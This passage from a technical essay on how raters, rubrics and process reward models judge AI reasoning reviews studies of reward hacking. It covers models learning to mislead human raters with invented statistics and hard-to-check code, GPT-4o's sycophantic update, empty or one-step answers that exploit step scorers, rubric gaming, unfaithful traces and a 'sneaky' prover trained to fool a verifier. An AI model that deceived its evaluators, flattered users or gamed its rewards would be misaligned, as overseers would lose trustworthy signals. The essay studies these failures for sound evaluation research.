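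Rater A's score is 9/14, or 0.64, and Rater B's is 6/14, or 0.43. The gap has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.21 of the scale, mainly because the list made Rater A notice two omissions. The remaining gap comes from one criterion. Rater A thinks step 4 addresses who would otherwise have driven, and Rater B thinks it assumes an answer. If the developer changes "addresses whether" to "gives a reason to think that", both raters will mark the criterion as not met and both scores will be 0.43.

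But the rubric leaves out Rater B's best objection. Its only criterion is whether the model compared the lost fares with the city's money. The model did, so both raters now agree perfectly on awarding two points, even though the step doesn't work.

Step labels would have failed in a different way, by not recording that the model had ignored the alternatives. A careful rater would mark step 1 as wrong, since the conclusion about affordability doesn't follow from a single year's surplus, and labelling would stop there.

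### Reliability at the cost of validity

The bus example supports a general objection to rubrics, that they increase agreement among raters by giving them an easier question. Raters can more easily tell whether a trace mentions something than whether it reasons well about it. A list of disconnected remarks could meet most of the criteria for the bus question, so training on rubric scores would reward a model for writing one.

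*MoReBench* contains some evidence for this worry. Experts wrote moral arguments of about 500 words at deliberately low, medium and high quality, and a language model scored them with the rubrics. The high-quality arguments averaged only 0.53. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, as the paper's description implies, they satisfied about half of the rubric by weight. But the formula printed in the paper subtracts points for each failure, which would put the share at about 77%. Either way, a rubric like this partly measures how much an argument covers, since even the good arguments left out much that other experts had thought important, perhaps because 500 words are too few for 23 criteria.

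Coverage also favours longer traces. In several model families, smaller models scored higher than larger ones, and the researchers suspect this is because the smaller models wrote longer traces, which had more chances to meet a criterion. Their stricter score divides coverage by the average trace length in thousands of characters. A model that scores 0.8 with 2,000 characters drops to 0.4, below one that scores 0.5 with 1,000. This removes the advantage of padding, but it also means that an argument twice as long has to score twice as high on coverage to rank equally.

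The reply to the objection is that unreliable ratings can't be very valid either. Let R be the reliability of a rating, and let c be the correlation between good reasoning and whatever the raters consistently reward. If the raters' errors are random, the correlation between their ratings and good reasoning is

c × √R

Suppose overall marks have a reliability of 0.36 but measure nearly the right thing (c = 0.9), while rubric scores have a reliability of 0.81 but capture less of what matters (c = 0.7). The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of several raters' scores.

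| Raters per trace | Overall mark | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The rubric is the better measure with one rater, even though it measures the wrong thing, but the overall mark is better with four. Averaging scores reduces random error but can't add what the rubric leaves out. These figures are invented, and c for overall marks may be well below 0.9, since raters also reward length and confidence. The rubric is the safer choice when a developer can afford only one rater or when those biases are strong.

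Direct evidence on validity is scarce and mostly concerns models that apply rubrics. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), scores from a model with a rubric correlated at 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a model that gave an overall verdict. The reported significance levels imply only about 50 cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The physicians also marked individual criteria, and if their scores came from those marks, the comparison was biased towards the rubric.

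*MoReBench* tests more directly whether rubrics reward reasoning over conclusions. Its rubrics gave significantly different scores to low-, medium- and high-quality arguments. A second group of experts wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusion in each of the 30 dilemmas, and these averaged 0.55, compared with 0.53 for the first group's. With so few dilemmas, the test could have missed a modest bias towards one side, and deliberately bad arguments may be easier to spot than honest mistakes. Still, the rubrics probably work better than an overall mark from a rater who has already taken a side.

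A developer can also catch some of what a rubric misses by adding an open question, such as whether the argument has a serious flaw that the rubric doesn't mention. Rater B could then report that the surplus covers only one year. Once a second person checks the objection, the developer can turn it into a new criterion, "shows that the money will be there every year", with a weight of +3. The argument for free buses doesn't meet this criterion, so both raters' scores for it drop from 0.43 to 0.35.

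## What models learn from these ratings

When two raters misread different steps, their errors tend to cancel out over thousands of labels. When both trust a confident tone, their errors add up, and a model trained on their labels learns to sound confident. A simple invented example shows the difference:

rating = quality + 0.5 × style + noise

Style stands for anything raters reward but shouldn't, and noise is a rater's random error. The three parts are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. A developer generates 16 outputs, averages the ratings of k raters for each, and keeps the output with the highest average. Compared with a random output, the expected gain in quality is

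1.77 / √(1 + 0.25 + 1/k)

and the gain in style is half of that. The best of 16 random draws from a normal distribution lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average, which is where the 1.77 comes from.

| Raters per output | Raters reward style | Gain in quality | Gain in style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| 9 | Yes | 1.51 | 0.76 |
| Unlimited | Yes | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 1 | No | 1.25 | 0 |
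| 9 | No | 1.68 | 0 |

Using nine raters instead of one strengthens selection for both quality and style by 29%. Still, if the developer only wants to pick a good output, noise is a bigger problem than bias in this example. Removing a single rater's bias raises the gain in quality only from 1.18 to 1.25, while adding eight biased raters raises it to 1.51.

Training reverses this, because the model can change what it writes and style is often easier to change than quality. Suppose one update would add 0.1 to quality and another would add 0.4 to style. The first raises the expected rating by 0.1 and the second by 0.2, so training favours style. Noise doesn't affect this comparison, since it averages out over many ratings, and adding raters would only make it clearer that the style update raises ratings more.

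### How a reward model can amplify a bias

Length is one of the easiest features for a model to change. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the benefit of RLHF came from length, using 7-billion-parameter models that are now long out of date. The study used three collections of paired answers: WebGPT, where human raters chose the better answer; Stack, where votes on a technical forum decided; and RLCD, where the preferences were generated automatically.

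To separate length from other improvements, they sorted outputs into groups of similar length and checked how much the reward rose within each group. They also trained models rewarded only for approaching a target length. Language models that simulate human raters then compared the results with the original model's outputs.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
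| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Preferred answer was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of length with the reward model's score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Win rate against the original model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the original model, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

A reward model can amplify a weak preference among raters. The WebGPT raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, and in some cases it may well have been better, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model made low-confidence predictions on most pairs, and that its confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer answer. The other qualities the raters cared about were apparently harder to learn.

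The simulated raters' preference for long answers only partly explains why the length-trained models won. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight outputs from the original model gave longer answers than training for length did, but those longer answers won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that training for length also made the answers more descriptive, because a penalty for straying from the original model discouraged repetition.

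One way to reduce the bias toward long answers is to balance the data, so that the preferred answer is longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half. This worked on Stack, where the model trained on balanced data gave shorter answers than the original model, and its answers beat those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length hardly changed. None of the remedies tested worked on all three datasets.

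### Learning to convince raters

A model might also learn to hide its mistakes, which is harder to notice than longer answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a programming contest problem. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could check people's verdicts against them.

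For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. A task-specific one imitated people's verdicts on answers with arguments, and a general one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they based the reward on a pilot study in which people usually tested a program with two or three simple inputs. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

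The researchers then had people judge outputs from before and after training, using 250 items per task. The 35 people who judged answers had the passage and three minutes per question. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The judges didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

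| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false-positive rate in the last row covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain its rise. The raters didn't become careless either. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds compared with 540).

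Raters' written reasons show what training changed. The original model's made-up evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and some of its arguments switched sides halfway. The trained model invented more plausible statistics, quoted selectively from the passage and stuck to one side. Raters overlooked errors about cause and effect in some of its arguments.

The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. They also had fewer of the common bugs that people look for first. Raters therefore relied more on their own simple tests, which the model had in effect been trained to pass. One wrong program passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same problem failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

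Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness and had people judge 160 of the items. Correctness rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the reward, rather than RLHF itself, made the models misleading.

### Was the test fair?

The models in this experiment were small, the raters had little time and the rewards were weak. In three minutes, raters could read about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage, so they had to rely heavily on the argument. Wen and colleagues chose the limits to resemble ordinary rating work, and they note that they didn't study raters of different ability. A rater with an hour would surely accept fewer wrong answers, but training could still affect such a rater.

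Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the experiment's code and found that neither reward model was given the passage when it scored an answer, so neither could tell whether the answer was correct. The model in training was given only the start of the passage, and 86% to 88% of these excerpts didn't contain enough information to answer the question, as judged by GPT-4o. The model therefore usually had no way to learn to answer correctly.

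Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer Llama model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it didn't fall as the reward rose, so the cut passages can't fully explain the original result.

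Wen and colleagues told their critics that they limited the information on purpose, because real raters often can't check everything. That is a reasonable choice for studying poor supervision, but their paper didn't mention it and presented the set-up as standard RLHF. The result is therefore better evidence of what RLHF does when nobody can check the answers than of what it usually does.

The critique only partly undermines the human results. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing their improved model was on the 28% of questions it still got wrong. They also didn't retrain the programming model. They found that about a third of the programming problems were cut short and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they doubt that this explains most of the effect. The reward in the programming experiment did depend on whether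 programs worked, though only on easy inputs, and raters still missed more of the errors.

The programming result is probably more relevant to rating reasoning. The reward resembled a check that people use, and training produced errors that the check misses. A rater who skims a proof for obvious slips could have the same problem.

### A sycophantic update to GPT-4o

Similar problems appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, after OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the reward signals for an update to its GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

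OpenAI's early assessment is that the votes and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the account doesn't establish how much of the damage the votes caused. But the explanation is plausible, because earlier experiments found that people rate flattering advice more highly.

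More votes wouldn't have solved the problem. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so random error in the votes was probably small.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their votes, their preferences between replies and how much they used the model. But a test that relies on users' approval can't easily reveal that a model has become too good at winning approval. OpenAI's other tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

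Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, though their main concern was its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' doubts look more decisive in hindsight, but they were useful because the testers judged the model against OpenAI's written standards for its behaviour, not just by whether they enjoyed using it.

Chandna and colleagues accept that rewards based on user feedback have led to misleading behaviour in real products, but they distinguish these rewards from those based on paid raters. Users judge replies about their own lives, while paid raters usually have instructions and less at stake. The GPT-4o case therefore shows that shared preferences can affect a large product, but not how strongly they affect the labels raters give to steps in mathematical solutions.

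### Step scores under training

Raters who label individual steps make a narrower judgement, so style might influence them less. But a process reward model (PRM) has to score text unlike anything its raters saw, and training will push a language model towards such text if it earns a high score. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without doing what the reward is meant to encourage.

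How a model can do this depends partly on how the developer combines the step scores. If the four-step solution with scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.60 and 0.98 stopped after the first step, its score would change as follows.

| Rule | All four steps | First step only |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.54 | 0.99 |
| Product | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.99 |

Summing the step rewards encourages extra steps, and the other two rules encourage giving up before the hard part. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) observed both problems in *Stop Summation*, using a process reward model trained on the human labels in PRM800K. When each step earned credit for the sum of the rewards that followed, models learned to write general thoughts about a problem without solving it, and training collapsed almost at once.

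Cheng and colleagues then used an approximate version of the minimum rule, which values a whole solution by its worst step. The resulting models did about as well as models trained on final answers, in about 30% of the training steps. But some runs still ended with answers of one step or none. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems reduced the hacking further and produced their best model.

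Using a program to check answers also carried risks. The program accepted some long, highly repetitive solutions because they reached the right answer, and training on them could collapse a model within five updates.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compared two PRMs trained with the same method on the same solutions from PRM800K. One learned from the human step labels, and the other only from a language model's estimates of where the first mistake was. They did about equally well at choosing the best of eight solutions, with average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1%.

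When trained with the human-label PRM, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed within 50 updates and wrote almost nothing but line breaks, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. With the other PRM, the same model completed its training and improved. But a more general model eventually exploited that PRM by writing one correct opening step and stopping. Asked to solve (c − 23)/2 = (2c + 5)/7, for example, it scored 0.98 for writing that it would cross-multiply, restating the equation and stopping.

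The researchers then trained a third PRM by the ordinary method, but with the second PRM's labels instead of human ones. The model stopped giving empty answers and instead wrote its whole solution as one long step. This suggests that the pattern of labels matters more than the training method. It also shows how a model can undo process supervision without breaking any rule, because a PRM given only one step has to score the whole solution at once.

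Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems didn't reliably help in this study, and one model started to hack its reward earlier with them than without. This result may differ from Cheng and colleagues' because the PRMs were different. Neither study shows how many answer checks are enough.

The raters are not to blame for the empty answers, since none of them approved a page of line breaks and anyone would reject one. The PRM had learned from solutions that people considered worth labelling, so it was never taught that a solution can't be blank. A developer can fix this kind of failure by adding examples of it, though this takes more labelling. Errors that raters accept are harder to fix, because a new round of labels would contain them too.

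### Style in step scores

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a PRM's reward came from style. They first tested two open PRMs on existing solutions. Rewording, lengthening or shortening a step usually changed its score by less than 0.1. But the earlier finding was that wordier steps score higher, so PRMs probably differ in how they respond to wordiness. Both PRMs also missed real faults, but not the same ones. When a solution belonged to a different problem, the Qwen PRM often still scored it highly, while the Skywork PRM usually marked it down.

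They then trained a small model on problems from the AIME competition, with PRM scores as the only reward. Under a smaller Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. Under the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero, as the model learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step".

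For the Skywork PRM, the researchers had the trained model's solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this part to style. Hardly any answers on the training problems were right, so the remaining 57% isn't necessarily better reasoning. It could include impressive-looking but mistaken calculations, which rewording doesn't remove.

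A developer who had relied on the first test would have concluded that style hardly mattered. Ordinary solutions seldom contain the phrases that a process reward model (PRM) overrates, but training against the PRM pushes a model toward them. To find out how reliably a PRM scores solutions during training, developers have to train a model against it.

These results may exaggerate the risk for stronger models. The trained model had 1.5 billion parameters and could solve very few AIME problems, so it could hardly earn reward by doing better mathematics. The same objection applies to the cut passages in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The Skywork PRM also estimates the chance of eventual success rather than judging whether each step is correct, so its failures aren't direct evidence against human step labels.

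It is still an open question whether human raters would resist persuasion if they labeled each step. Wen and colleagues asked their raters for only one verdict per output and name finer-grained feedback as future work.

### Rubrics under training

Rubrics have the advantage that a model can't earn much by writing nothing. Their weakness is that the criteria are fixed in advance and one can make up for another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual reward as

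(weight of criteria met, minus penalties) / total weight of positive criteria

and limits it to the range from 0 to 1. In the rubric for free buses, an argument that meets the three criteria with a weight of +2 scores 6/12, or 0.50, even if it meets neither of the more important ones. An argument that compares free buses with another use of the money and gives evidence about ridership scores only 5/12, or 0.42. If the easy criteria are also the ones a model can learn to meet most quickly, training will favour the worse argument. A developer can group criteria so that none of them counts unless all are met, although one mistaken verdict would then cost the argument the whole group.

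Judges can also reward empty assurances, generic safety advice or cautious qualifications when the content a criterion requires is missing, which *MetaRubric* (2026) calls "Vacuous Credit". For the bus argument, an invented example is "The city should of course weigh this carefully against other priorities", which mentions other uses of the money without comparing anything.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to catch such errors during training. Every 20 updates, a stronger judge from a different family of models grades the same answers as the training judge. If the training judge increasingly marks criteria as met when the stronger one doesn't, the model is probably learning to get credit without meeting them. This check can't reveal mistakes that both judges make or anything the rubric leaves out.

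The second problem can be large. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of three frontier models, including GPT-5.4, to compare answers to medical prompts from before and after training on rubrics. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. A strong model had checked answers against the criteria during training, so careless checking is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

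The trained model had apparently met more of the listed criteria by sacrificing qualities that the rubrics didn't list, such as precision, relevance and brevity. But the judges without rubrics were language models too, and they may have been wrong to prefer some of the original answers. Physicians might prefer the longer answers if they contained an essential warning. The result does show that meeting more criteria can stop being a good sign of a better answer after training, even if it was one before.

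### When the trace is not the computation

Even when raters correctly judge a reasoning trace to be sound, the trace may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. The degree to which it does is called faithfulness, and raters who see only the text can't measure it.

In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, for example, the models trained with the original code gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of the questions. After each answer, they gave an argument about the passage to defend it. These arguments can't have decided the answers, because the letter hardly ever changed even though the passages and questions did.

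A rater judging one of these arguments would have had little chance of noticing the habit. Half of the answers would be right by luck, and some of the arguments for them might be good. The habit became obvious only when the researchers counted the letters over many questions. Step labels have the same limitation, since they record whether a step follows and not whether the model used it to reach its answer.

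A model can also get better at choosing answers without getting better at explaining them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct choices on the reading questions, the model chose better, but its explanations remained unconvincing and many raters answered that they were unsure. A rater who judged the model by its explanations would have underestimated how well it chose answers.

Both examples come from small models that wrote a justification after their answer. In a long calculation, a model's written reasoning is more likely to be faithful if the model builds on its intermediate results, because it may be unable to reach the answer without them. Researchers can test this by altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes. If someone changes a crucial number and the model still reaches the same answer, it probably relied little on that step. This test requires access to the model,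 so a rater can't do it by reading more carefully.

Examining a model's internal activity instead of its text has not been reliable either. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs this way, using a method that had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them under certain conditions. The method did little better than chance on the model that had learned to mislead raters through RLHF.

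Rewarding a model for how its reasoning trace looks can make the trace less informative about how the model reached its answer. Training on step labels changes the text that earns the reward, but the rest of the model's computation needs to change only where the text depends on it. A model that reached an answer by a shortcut could keep the shortcut and learn to write a better derivation. Raters would then see better reasoning, and their labels could be correct judgements of the text even though the model still used the shortcut.

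A developer who wants a sound proof for others to check can accept this, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. The problem is more serious if the developer wants to use the trace to detect a shortcut, a guess or an unstated motive. DeepSeek avoids part of this problem by scoring only the final summary for helpfulness, but it also gives up the reward for good reasoning that step labels were supposed to provide.

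## Helping raters and replacing them

A developer whose raters miss errors can have a model help the raters, or have a model or program judge instead. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ranks the options by how much people have to keep supplying during training. At the lowest level, people judge every output. At the next, they build something reusable, such as a reward model or a rubric, which then judges new outputs. At higher levels, the reward no longer depends on human evaluation, and at the highest, models also invent their own tasks.

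A method can rank high on the ladder and still be unreliable. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence.

### Critiques written by models

The smallest change is to show raters a model's list of possible mistakes and leave the verdict to them. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) tested this with people looking for flaws in answers. With the model's critiques, people reported more flaws at every level of severity, took only slightly longer and gave the answers lower ratings. Reports of minor flaws increased the most, and complaints that an answer had left something out rose more than complaints that it was wrong.

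Raters edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used, either because the critiques were good or because the raters copied them without much thought. Because the model had learned from the same pool of raters, it could remind them of faults they already knew to look for, but it was less likely to point out a kind of error none of them recognised.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained language models to critique computer code. On code with errors that models had made naturally, the critics' comments were preferred to human ones in 63% of comparisons, and the critics caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", although most of those tasks didn't involve code. This shows that raters had given top marks to some flawed answers, but it doesn't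 show how often they did so.

The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to abandon a correct verdict. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. In an invented example of how this can happen, 20 of 100 traces with right answers contain an error. A critic reports a problem in 16 of those 20 and in 24 of the 80 sound traces. A rater who checks the reports rejects 18 of the 24 false ones, but also 2 of the 16 true ones.

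| | Trace errors found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater accepts every report | 16 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 40% |
| Rater checks every report | 14 of 20 | 6 of 80 | 70% |

The critic's list left out four of the errors in the trace, so a rater who reads only the list will miss them too.

These critics are old, but developers still use the method. The judges who graded olympiad proofs in 2025 said o4-mini's lists of possible problems helped them. Counting the errors that raters find with and without such help would give better evidence, but it requires traces whose errors are already known. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides annotations of such errors.

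### Solutions written to be checked

A developer can also train the model to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why this might be necessary by rewarding a model from the GPT-4 family only for right answers to primary-school problems. Its solutions grew longer, included several methods for each question and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

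To prevent this, they paired the model, which they call the prover, with a much smaller verifier. Each round of training has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to score solutions with right answers above solutions with wrong ones.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for right answers that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong answers that the verifier scores highly.

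The next verifier also trains on the sneaky solutions, so the prover needs subtler flaws to fool it. The simplest version of the prover's reward is

reward = V if the answer suits the role, and −2 if it doesn't

where V is the verifier's score. This version worked poorly. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles soon developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking any mathematics. They got better results by penalising every solution that scored below the average for its batch, whether or not its answer suited the role. The size of the verifier mattered too. One about a thousandth of the prover's size worked well, but training was unstable with one ten times smaller, and a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

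The researchers then had 75 people judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Excluding four people who did no better than chance left 15,983 verdicts. People became slower and less accurate when the prover was trained only for right answers, especially on problems it couldn't reliably solve. With the helpful prover, they became faster and more accurate from round to round.

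By the end of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those from before training. The method therefore kept solutions readable as the model improved, but didn't make them more readable. The helpful prover also got fewer answers right than the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid this loss of accuracy by reasoning in any form and then writing a separate proof for the reader.

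They also report that people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions over the rounds. This result comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected it.

The main limitation for rating reasoning is that "correct" meant having the right final answer. The instructions asked people to judge the whole solution, but anyone who rejected a solution with the right answer because its reasoning was wrong would have counted as mistaken. The sample solution in the instructions reaches the right answer, 260 pounds, partly by arguing "since the pink frog is a green toad". The instructions said to be lenient about language, so most people would probably let this pass, as they might the mask problem. The experiment shows that training can help hurried people recognise wrong answers, but not that it helps them find bad reasoning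 behind right ones, and neither the verifier nor the prover was rewarded for helping with that.

### Labels that raters correct

Raters have less to do when a model labels every step first and they only correct its labels. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts steps in reasoning traces into 17 kinds, such as proposing a hypothesis or checking earlier work. A model filled in the labels and the researchers reviewed them, which let them concentrate on the difficult steps. They labelled 9,841 steps this way, and the model labelled another 267,693 alone.

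The model's labels matched the experts' with a kappa of 0.811 when each step had equal weight, but 0.594 when each kind of step had equal weight. The model did worse on rare kinds, such as working out why an earlier attempt had failed. Trace errors can be rare too, so a model could agree well with experts overall and still label those errors poorly. The experts also started from the model's suggested labels, so some of the agreement may come from suggestions they left unchanged.

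*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested how far people defer to such suggestions. In an experiment with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 labels on subjective tasks, suggestions from a language model made people more confident but no faster. People adopted many of the suggestions, and the overall mix of labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers graded the model against the assisted labels, its F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, was up to 0.56 higher on some labels than against unassisted ones.

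Adopting a model's suggestion isn't always a mistake, since the suggestion may include something the rater overlooked, and a subjective task has no answer key to check against. But the risk is greater with pre-filled step labels than with critiques. A critique that flags a nonexistent error still gives the rater a reason to check the step. When a model misses an error in a trace, the rater sees a step already marked "correct" and has no prompt to check it. A developer could measure this effect by leaving some steps blank and deliberately mislabelling others, then comparing how many errors raters catch in each group.

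### Raters who use AI without permission

Some raters consult a model even though their employer forbids it. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article in 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this. One contractor said that employers let people go for it "all the time". Mercor, which hires such contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. An internal document suggests that OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors.

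The people who review contractors' work can't use AI either, not even to correct their grammar or translate. They also can't use AI detectors, which are unreliable according to their instructions, and must instead judge the overall pattern of signs such as repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast work. Reviewers mustn't tell contractors which signs gave them away, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

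Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing responses at random or deliberately choosing the worst. The report relies on a few anonymous people and some internal documents, so it can't show how common any of this is.

Random or hostile ratings may do less damage than secret AI use. Suppose careful raters choose the better of two answers 80% of the time. If 5% of the raters choose at random and another 5% reverse their real preference, the better answer still gets

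0.90 × 80% + 0.05 × 50% + 0.05 × 20% = 75.5%

of the votes. The ratings are noisier but still favour the better answer. Raters who consult the same chatbot all pass on its preferences, including its mistakes, and they also agree with one another more often. A high kappa could then be a sign that the developer is paying people for a model's opinion.

### Step labels from continuations

If a developer has an answer key, a program can produce step labels without any raters. Math-Shepherd, a dataset that Peiyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the best-known method. The program cuts a solution off after a step, has a language model finish it several times, and counts how many of the finished solutions reach the right answer. If K of N continuations succeed, the step's score is

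score = K / N

People supply only the answer key, and the score doesn't measure whether the step is sound. The table uses steps from the mask problem and from DeepSeek-R1's equation with nested square roots. The third step and all the counts are invented.

| Step | Sound? | Right answers from 8 continuations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three outings at two masks each use six masks a day | Yes | 8 | 1.00 |
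| There are 2 days in a day, so 6 × 2 = 12 | No | 8 | 1.00 |
| He uses 3 + 2 = 5 masks a day | No | 1 | 0.13 |
| x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0 | Yes | 2 | 0.25 |

The garbled mask step gets a perfect score because the number 12 is already there and every continuation can copy it. The equation is correct but gets a low score because most continuations fail to factorise it. A stronger model would factorise it more often, which would raise the score of the same step. As Pisano and Navigli (2026) write in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, the method measures a step's utility, not its intrinsic correctness.

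Many developers turn the score into a yes-or-no label. If one success in eight attempts is enough for a step to count as correct, a false step from which the model recovers 30% of the time will pass with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. A sound but difficult step that leads to the right answer 20% of the time will fail with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%.

The score is also noisy. If a continuation has a chance q of succeeding, the standard deviation of the score is

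√(q × (1 − q) / N)

With q = 0.5 and 16 continuations, this is 0.125, so one run could easily give 6 successes and the next 10. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore train a PRM to predict both the chance of success and how reliable that prediction is. They used it to choose among 16 solutions to problems with images, marking down solutions with many uncertain steps. This raised final-answer accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points over an ordinary PRM, depending on the underlying model. But the PRM still predicts success, so more continuations would make the garbled mask step's perfect score more certain.

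### Step labels without an answer key

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* does without the answer key as well. It starts from the probabilities that a language model gives to the marks "+" and "−" after each step. Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model gives "+" probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, each time with all earlier steps marked "+". The plausibility of each possible verdict is then a product of mark probabilities.

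| First mistake | Calculation | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.05 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.22 |

The method scores a batch of solutions in one prompt, so the verdicts on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. A PRM built on the same language model then learns to predict verdicts that get a high joint score. The researchers had to correct for a flaw in this score, which could at first become very high when the verdicts placed every solution's first mistake at the same step, regardless of where the real mistakes were.

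On *ProcessBench*, where experts had marked the first mistake, the unsupervised PRM did better than the same language model judging each solution separately. Each score below is the harmonic mean of the percentage of flawed solutions in which the method found the first mistake and the percentage of sound solutions it accepted.

| Problems | Separate verdicts | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 |
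| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 |

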